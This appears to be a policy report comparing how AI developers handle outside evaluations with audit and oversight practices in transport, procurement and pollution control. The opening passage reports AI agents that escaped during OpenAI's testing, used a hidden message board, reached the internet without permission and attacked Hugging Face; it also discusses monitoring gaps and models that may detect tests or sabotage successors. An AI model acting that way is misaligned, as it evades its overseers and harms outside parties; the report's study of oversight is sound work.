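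The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Almost all their data came from July 7 to 13. They could not assess how far the intrusion had gone, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a broader system in which companies would log such incidents systematically and independent investigators would look for the root causes of the worst ones.

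OpenAI published its response, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the investigators' report. OpenAI reported that it had paused some training of its newest models and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also now required automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during many kinds of training and testing. When one of the most severe alerts arrived, staff had to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

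The outside investigation probably had little to do with OpenAI's response. The attack itself had given OpenAI plenty of reason to act, and the company had announced the pause before METR and Redwood published anything. OpenAI had not asked them what to change, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that their assessment informed the company's own analysis.

OpenAI also admitted that it had missed a warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. At NASA, engineers' objections also failed to reach the top, but the commission found that people had played down the problem in briefings. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone played down this warning, and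 the information may have stayed with the team.

OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. In its survey answers for the safety index, OpenAI had written that its monitoring ran "across all standard internal coding agent deployments", but the monitors did not run on the tests in which the incident happened. OpenAI has since calculated that, if the monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood could not check that claim under their agreement. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some information.

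The July safety index had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model, instead of afterward. The advice was close to the actual problem, but following it would not have prevented the incident, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was assessing them.

### What the cases have in common

The table puts these cases next to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

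| Assessor and subject | Advice or finding | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on an early Claude Opus 4 | Do not deploy it | Changed the model, questioned how realistic the tests were, released a later version |
| METR, SecureBio and Kang on the testing of gpt-oss | 22 recommendations | Changed tests and text in response to 11, kept its thresholds private |
| Stein-Perlman on several developers' evaluation reports | Explain which results would indicate danger | No direct public reply |
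| Future of Life Institute on nine developers | Measurable thresholds, audits and other reforms | Mistral disputed the method in writing, xAI did not answer the survey |
| OpenAI's own testers on a GPT-4o update (internal warning) | The model felt slightly off | Released it, then withdrew it after users complained |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | An account of the agents' behavior, with remedies outside the agreement | Delayed training and added monitoring, mostly because of the incident itself |
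| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Better evidence and clearer wording | Changed its text and evidence, defended its redactions |

The most expensive changes, withdrawing a product and delaying training, followed failures the public could see. Outside assessments on their own mostly led to better tests and clearer documents. Apollo's advice may be an exception, since Anthropic changed the model before releasing it. But Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behavior and might have fixed it anyway.

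This pattern could also come from the way cases become public. Suppose a company receives 20 outside findings, acts on 10 and dismisses 10. If it publicizes 8 of the findings it acted on and 2 of those it dismissed, it will appear to act on 80 percent of outside findings. If the cases come from leaks and critics instead, and the proportions are reversed, it will appear to act on 20 percent. Both processes probably operate here, and nobody knows how much each contributes. A developer may also be able to end an evaluation quietly, so that outsiders never learn of it.

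The sample also overrepresents companies that give outsiders access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, but not xAI. But the developer is not always responsible for a missing report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because METR had limited capacity and was already working with the company on a longer assessment.

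A company can also give advice its due weight and still decline it. Reviewers don't have to carry out what they recommend, so they have little reason to leave out a suggestion that might help slightly. A company that adopted all 22 recommendations for gpt-oss might not have been evaluating them at all. To prove that OpenAI gave too little weight to the 11 it declined, someone would have to show that they would have been worth the time, for example by running the missing tests and finding a dangerous ability.

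In this record, events have clearly proved right only two warnings, both from inside OpenAI. They were its testers' unease about GPT-4o and its team's observations in May 2026. Both came to light because something went wrong, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt that a model was slightly off and no problem followed.

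## Who decides what an outside evaluator may see and publish?

Outside evaluators seldom have a legal right to enter a lab, so they work on whatever terms the lab will accept. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face incident, the agreement excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies from the investigation. Such limits can weaken a finding before anyone decides how much weight to give it.

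### Which model, and when

The developer usually chooses which version of a model an outsider tests. Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix problems, but also a reason to set the results aside. Anthropic gave such a reason when it attributed Apollo's results on Claude Opus 4 to a fault it later corrected. If the outsider gets only the final version, the developer has little time left to act, and its staff may have been using the model for months. A developer can also provide both. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates.

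Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version come too late for some dangers. A misaligned model might do harm inside the company before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to alarms, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. And a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

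Apollo wants evaluators to be "embedded", meaning they work with a company over time and have the same access as an employee. It was taking steps to become such an evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But its main example is a good one, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during development, when there was no final version to test.

Test results also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A developer that gives an evaluator a model without the harness its own staff use may therefore get a reassuring result without intending to mislead anyone.

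Time limits have a similar effect, because evaluators with less time must rely more on what the company has already measured and written down. METR's 2026 pilot assessed four companies within a four-week window, while its later investigation of Anthropic alone took eleven weeks.

### What the evaluator may learn and repeat

For its early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR relied mostly on documents and Anthropic's answers to its questions. For the first review, METR (2025) obtained additional private evidence in writing and in conversation. For the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the report whose staff survey METR criticized, it also received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR had far more information than the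 public, but it could ask only about things it knew of or suspected.

An evaluator normally promises confidentiality in return for such material. If a tester reports no serious problem, readers need to know whether the tester would have been free to report one. OpenAI has made this easier to judge by publishing some of the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers.

An evaluator bound to secrecy can still tell the public whether the secrecy is justified. METR read the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. In 2025 it had found the redactions in the pilot sabotage report justified on balance. Readers then have an outsider's word that the redactions don't hide a serious problem, though they can't check it themselves.

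### Reviews that Anthropic could block

In early 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports. The same terms still applied to the review METR published on October 20, and they also let Anthropic redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for later work.

A company's veto over a review can influence the evaluators even if the company never uses it. Evaluators who have spent weeks on a review may soften a sentence if they think it could lead the company to block the whole document. Nobody outside can measure this effect, and the evaluators may not notice it themselves. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which is reassuring about the last stage of the work but is weak evidence that the evaluators softened nothing earlier.

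### Four companies that could leave silently

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under different terms in a pilot between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

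No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which some of its reports needed company approval. But it also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

One reason was that a company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its private information. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and an evaluator starts work at 20 of the 100. It finds the problem at 10, and those 10 withdraw. The public sees 10 clean reports and hears nothing about the other 90 companies, 50 of which have the problem. A company without a report is then 56 percent likely to have it, only slightly more than the 50 percent for a company picked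 at random. If the evaluator had published a list of the companies it started with, readers could see which 10 had withdrawn. Some companies would withdraw for innocent reasons, such as a staff shortage, but they could explain that.

A silent exit can thus protect a company better than a veto if the public knows which reviews are under way. Readers know that four companies finished the pilot, but under its terms they would not have learned of any company that started and left.

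The companies could also redact or anonymize private information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also said its need for future access had affected the work. It depends on good relationships with the companies, so it offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment.

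Careful authors cut claims that are weak and beside the point, but if an evaluator cuts weak criticism and keeps equally weak praise, its report will favor the company even if every sentence is true. METR's account doesn't show whether it would have cut such praise, but readers can ask because METR disclosed its cuts. Other evaluators may have made the same choices without disclosing them. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

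### Six evaluators in Anthropic's offices

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR staff had moved in and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

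Under the new terms, Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether something belongs in one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

| Question | Reviews with a veto | Pilot, early 2026 | Terms announced in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could METR see? | Unredacted reports, some internal drafts, answers to questions | Internal models with their raw reasoning, private information from four companies | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
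| Could a company stop publication? | Yes | No, but it could withdraw before approving its private information | No |
| What could a company remove? | Any part of the review | Private information about itself | Information in defined categories, as Anthropic interprets them |

Giving up the veto is a substantial concession, because the company can no longer suppress a conclusion it dislikes. But a conclusion published without its reasons is easier to ignore, so it matters a great deal how Anthropic interprets the categories.

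### A conclusion without most of its evidence

The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of the new arrangement. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions, on the grounds that it was confidential and could help other developers go faster.

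METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It used this right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR describes a broader redaction right than EconoTimes does. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" in the assessment, and did not mention categories. METR had started this work in August, so part of it may have been done under earlier terms. The categories may also be so broad that they cover nearly all private information.

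A redaction category meant to stop competitors from catching up also affects some findings more than others. Evidence that AI has made research much faster is likely to include details of how a company achieved it, which competitors would want. Evidence that AI has made little difference would often be less useful to them, and so safer to publish. Even if Anthropic applies the category honestly, it may therefore redact more of the evidence for the more alarming conclusion.

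On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full report, including the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted information, for the same reason it had given METR. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

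Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from publication, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's argument is a good answer to Anthropic's stated reason. The harm White described would come from competitors reading the material, and a confidential copy need not reach them. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely and other parliaments would soon ask for the same thing. But it has already trusted METR's staff with the material, so it evidently thinks some outsiders can keep it confidential.

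Redactions also affect how much weight people outside Anthropic should give METR's findings. By the earlier rule, the right weight depends on the error expected from each side. Suppose a legislator's own guess about the pace of research has a typical error of 0.5. If she could follow METR's evidence, she might expect METR to be off by 0.3, and should give its estimate a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. If she can't see the evidence and allows for an error of 0.6 instead, the weight falls to 0.41. That lower weight is justified, since she has less reason to trust the estimate, so it doesn't count as discounting. The redactions don't justify a lower weight from Anthropic, because it has seen everything it removed.

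### Payment and personal ties

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please that developer, and experiments with auditors in other fields have found that who pays them affects what they report. METR avoids the most direct form of this problem by taking no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR uses the companies' models for free, in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial test, but it may not meet the operational one, because a company could make much of its work harder by cutting off its access.

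Personal ties are harder to remove. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

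This is a fair standard, but few people know enough about frontier AI to do METR's work, and many of them know one another. Excluding everyone with friends at the labs would leave fewer evaluators, and they would probably be less expert. METR compromised in the autumn assessment by having a colleague check the work of the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic. This protects against one person's bias, but not against sympathy shared by the whole organization. Six evaluators who spend their working days in Anthropic's offices may also become more sympathetic to the people around them.

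METR's bargaining position may be getting stronger, because Anthropic and other companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that drove away every evaluator would visibly break that pledge, but it could replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organizations.

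### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic has since compared its arrangement with METR to the one banks have with resident examiners.

A resident examiner can watch a bank over time and ask follow-up questions, without having to rely on a report written for outsiders. METR's staff can now do much the same at Anthropic.

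A bank examiner has authority that METR lacks, because the examiner works for a government agency whose powers come from law. The bank can't end the examination because it dislikes a finding, and the agency can order the bank to change. Gyges objects in an essay that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which partly answer the objection by letting METR publish without permission. But the new terms don't give METR the power to order anything, and Anthropic offered the access voluntarily.

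Because of this difference, secrecy does more harm at Anthropic than at a bank. In the United States, examiners' reports on individual banks are mostly confidential, and the public sees even less of them than of METR's assessment. The system can still work, because the agency that reads the full report can act on it. METR's only power is to persuade other people, and Anthropic's redactions reduce it. Giving a confidential copy to a regulator or a parliamentary committee would make the arrangement more like the one for banks.

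Gyges goes further and writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's record at Anthropic counts against that, because it has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to the company. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight could have found a more lenient evaluator. The comparison with bank examiners is still misleading if it leads the public to think that an evaluator at Anthropic already has a bank regulator's powers.

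### Rules for evaluators

Developers and evaluators have begun to write down what a good evaluation requires. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that internal teams know their systems best and that outsiders contribute independent methods and specialized expertise. It argues that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes but not replace them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) presents lessons from the company's experience and recommends ways to design valid tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. It notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Such tests can badly underestimate an agent that works for hours with software tools. OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform emerging standards.

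Better test design would address some of the usual reasons for dismissing an outside result. If a developer and an evaluator agree beforehand on how to run a test, the developer can't easily object afterward that the evaluator used the wrong tools. But even a perfect test is of little use to the public if the developer can withhold the result. OpenAI is itself one of the companies that outsiders test, so evaluators have reason to write their own standards.

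METR's published approach to risk assessment includes the right to disclose redactions, a right it used in November. A developer can easily accept this rule because it discloses that information was redacted without revealing the information itself. The rule would have filled one gap in the pilot, where METR mentioned only the redactions it thought highly relevant.

Access and disclosure don't guarantee a sound assessment. The think tank Brookings made this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Solaiman, whose employer may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, said that reviewers need suitable expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may also require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI closely guard the weights of their leading models.

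In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), speaking for herself and not METR, argued that much of the talk of auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could simply verify. She concluded that the evidence itself should be public, because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see.

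Financial auditing illustrates her point. An auditor can approve a company's accounts in a few sentences because detailed rules define what approval means, and another auditor could apply the same rules. No such rules exist for deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research, and METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence it saw. Other researchers might resolve some of that disagreement if they could examine it too.

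## What has made organizations in other fields act on outside assessments?

An organization can read an outside evaluator's report and change nothing, even if the evaluator had full access and could publish freely. Governments and companies in other fields have worked on this problem for decades by correcting forecasts by rule, changing who pays the assessor, requiring written answers and letting employees bet on results. The evidence for these methods ranges from a randomized trial to counts of accepted recommendations.

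### Britain's required uplifts

In 2003 the British government began to require reference class forecasting for large public projects. The rule covered Treasury projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million, according to Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The method works like this:

1. Planners choose a class of finished projects that is large enough to be informative but narrow enough to be comparable.
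2. They work out how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate, which gives a distribution of overruns.
3. They decide what chance of an overrun to accept and find the percentage that only that share of past projects exceeded. This percentage is the uplift.
4. They add the uplift to the new project's estimate.

Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI calculated the first uplifts for British transport projects in 2004. Half of the railways in their reference class had gone over budget by more than 40 percent, and a fifth by more than 57 percent. A railway estimated at £200 million would therefore need a budget of £280 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £314 million for an 80 percent chance. The equivalent uplifts for roads were 15 and 32 percent. The right uplift also depends on when planners make the estimate, so later research for the government compared final costs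 with estimates from several stages of approval. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* examines that research.

Park tested whether budgets became more accurate. In a Treasury study of 50 public projects from before the rule, the average overrun was 38 percent. It was 5 percent among 39 large transport projects that the government approved after the rule. The government had aimed for half of these later projects to stay within budget, and 62 percent did. Park also examined 68 American transport projects, whose planners had used computer simulations instead of a reference class. Those budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70 percent of the time, but only 53 percent were.

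The fall from 38 to 5 percent probably exaggerates the improvement. The earlier study covered public procurement in general, but 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. Park could include only completed projects and count only cost growth after full design, when much of the usual growth has already happened. The 62 percent could also be luck, since if each of the 39 projects had an even chance, they would do that well about one time in ten.

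The planners were apparently about as optimistic as before, and the uplift made up for it. The British roads cost 4.7 percent more than their budgets on average. If those budgets included the full 15 percent uplift, the roads cost about 20 percent more than the estimates before the uplift (1.15 × 1.047 = 1.20), which is close to the usual overrun for roads without any correction. The uplift could not be used to predict which projects would go badly, and individual results still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

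Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works on planners who deliberately understate costs. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should reduce deliberate bias too, as long as an independent agency carries out the check, because it relies on past results instead of the planner's judgment. Park's results support Kahneman's view, but planners who know the uplift in advance could offset it. Someone who needs a road to appear to cost £100 million can submit an estimate of £87 million, which the 15 percent uplift raises to about £100 million. If this had become common, the gap between estimates before the uplift and final costs should have grown. The 20 percent figure doesn't suggest that it did, though it comes from a small sample.

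Managers tend to spend the money they have, so a generous budget tends to raise costs. A department that adds 57 percent to every railway's budget may make the final costs more predictable but also higher.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Under the rules, the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Many audits were priced below the cost of taking the required pollution readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

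Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the usual one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

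Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Particulate pollution gave the clearest evidence of invention. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

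| Share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

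The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the average reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

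The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant assigned to it got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Even with checks, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose them.

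Back-checking a modest share of readings can catch an auditor who regularly invents them. If an auditor invents one reading at each of ten plants and each reading has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, there is an 89 percent chance that engineers will remeasure at least one invented reading (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Back-checks work in Gujarat because a second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same procedure. They would work less well for assessments that rest on judgment, because a second assessor may honestly reach a different answer.

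The trial also depended on a regulator that plants had reason to fear. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10 percent of the plants. If it had never punished anyone, more honest reports would probably not have reduced pollution.

### A duty to answer

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and government agencies, but it can't order anyone to follow them. By law, the Department of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation it receives, and give its reasons if it refuses any part. The board decides whether each response is acceptable and follows the recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years. Its public database includes the correspondence, so anyone can see which recommendations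 were refused and by whom.

Most recipients of recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) eventually comply. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, cites an earlier review of nearly 9,000 recommendations from 1967 to 1995, of which recipients accepted and implemented more than 80 percent. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for each year from 1988 to 2008. The rates vary so little that they are probably cumulative, which would hide a good or bad year. In 2025 the board closed 67 responses as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

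The record looks worse for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and receives most of the board's aviation recommendations. *Up in the Air*, by InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center, examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA. For nearly a quarter of them, the board had either closed the recommendation after judging the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after another crash.

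A high acceptance rate can also mean that many of the recommendations are cheap to carry out. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, because a lock ring was missing from its tail controls, and all ten people on board died. The board asked the manufacturer to improve its maintenance instructions, and the manufacturer did. The change may save lives, but it costs the company little. Suppose 80 of every 100 recommendations are cheap and recipients accept 95 percent of those, while 20 are expensive and they accept 30 percent. The overall rate is 82 percent, about what the board reports, even though recipients refuse most of the expensive ones. Nobody knows whether the real split looks like this because researchers have barely studied the recommendations since the 1990s, as Roggow points out.

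Responses to the board's recommendations can vary widely, even after a single accident. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations that March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). In January 2026 the board issued 50 more. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

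The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, relies on a similar duty. When it makes a recommendation, the head of the agency must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what the agency has done about it. The statement also goes to the committees that approve the agency's budget. The GAO then checks for itself whether the agency has acted. It measures the share of recommendations implemented after four years, because in its experience agencies rarely implement the rest later. In recent years this share has been roughly 70 to 80 percent.

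The four-year limit makes it harder for the GAO to raise its rate by waiting. But the GAO also sets itself a target for the rate, which gives its auditors a reason to recommend changes that agencies will accept. They could raise the rate by recommending only what agencies already planned to do.

Neither body's figures show how much the duty to answer contributes. Some recipients would have made the changes anyway, especially after a fatal accident, and there is no comparison group of recommendations that recipients could ignore. The duty does make refusals visible, so anyone investigating a second crash can find out whether the board had asked for a change after the first, who declined and what reason they gave.

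### Letting employees bet against the plan

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. If a contract pays $1 when a project finishes on time and sells for 70 cents, the traders together put the chance of that at about 70 percent. Some companies have run such markets among their own staff. The traders are insiders, so this isn't strictly outside assessment, but it gives managers a forecast that doesn't come from the people running the project. Employees can also convey bad news through their trades without having to tell their boss.

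In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a large materials company. Cowgill had helped set up Google's markets while working there. At all three companies, the markets forecast better than the companies' own experts. Ford was the hardest test, because it has long employed specialists to forecast weekly car sales. The market's mean squared error was about 25 percent lower than theirs, so its typical error was about 14 percent smaller. But the sample was only 78 forecasts, for six models over 13 weeks, and a difference that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten.

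Market prices reflected some of the optimism that the markets were supposed to correct. Google's markets were open to every employee, and many were about the company's official quarterly goals. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 working version of *Corporate Prediction Markets* reports the strongest bias in markets on whether projects would finish on time. It estimates that a project priced at an even chance of finishing on time really had about a one-in-four chance. Markets on how many people would use Google's products had no clear bias of this kind.

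People working on the project and their friends made more of the optimistic trades. They may have wanted to impress management, or may have believed in the project. New employees also traded optimistically, perhaps because they did not yet know that a deadline at Google was often a goal rather than a forecast. The optimism rose and fell with the company's share price. After the shares rose 2 percent in a day, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual. Employees trying to mislead managers would have had little reason to trade more optimistically when the shares rose, so at least some of the optimism was probably sincere.

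The bias shrank over the two and a half years of data and had essentially disappeared by the end. Traders with good records made money by betting against the optimists, while those with poor records tended to stop trading. Committees seldom correct bias this way, because a member whose forecasts are always too hopeful can keep the same influence for years.

Companies can ignore a forecast even when it is more accurate. A senior Google executive admitted at a company-wide meeting that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a leader for an important new project, as its prediction market had forecast. He joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the post and filled it that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also knew of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after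 it predicted trouble for a project, including one project that became a well-known disaster.

The managers may have had good reasons. They may already have known about the problem and seen no benefit in discouraging the staff. A market that predicts an important product will fail can also create inside information, which a public company might have to disclose to shareholders. Still, managers who can shut down a forecast are most likely to do so when the news is bad.

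### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, but the agency has long delegated much of the work to manufacturers. Selected employees check their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing certified much of the 737 MAX this way.

The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

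The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. Boeing later made the software considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

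There are serious arguments for delegation. The manufacturer's engineers know the design best, the FAA could never hire enough people to repeat all their work, and flying became much safer during the decades when the agency relied on them. But Boeing's representatives had expertise and access without being independent of the company. The arrangement resembled the old audit system in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the companies they assessed and the regulator seldom repeated their measurements.

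People who depend on an employer can stay silent without planning to deceive anyone, but Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. The manufacturer still pays their salaries. The NTSB determined that a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024 because four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. That was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether the new certification rules work.

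### Matching the design to the cause

Organizations may discount outside assessments because of honest optimism, because someone gains from a false figure, or because a defensive routine keeps bad news from being discussed. Each design works mainly against one of these:

| Design | Cause it treats best | Why it can work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required uplift | Honest optimism | It corrects the budget even if planners still believe their own estimate | Planners lower their estimates in advance |
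| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | Strategic misstatement | A false report no longer wins business and may cost the auditor money | Nobody can repeat the measurement, or nobody acts on it |
| Public duty to answer | Defensiveness | Silence and refusal become part of a permanent record | The recipient agrees politely and delays |
| Prediction market | Defensiveness, and optimism once traders have experience | Employees can profit from bad news without having to announce it | Managers close the market |

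McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* describes delusion and deception as hard to tell apart in practice and recommends addressing both at once. It advises executives to combine reference class forecasting with rewards for planners whose forecasts prove accurate and penalties for those whose forecasts are seriously misleading. This is professional advice and not a test of the method, but it is consistent with the evidence from Britain and Gujarat.

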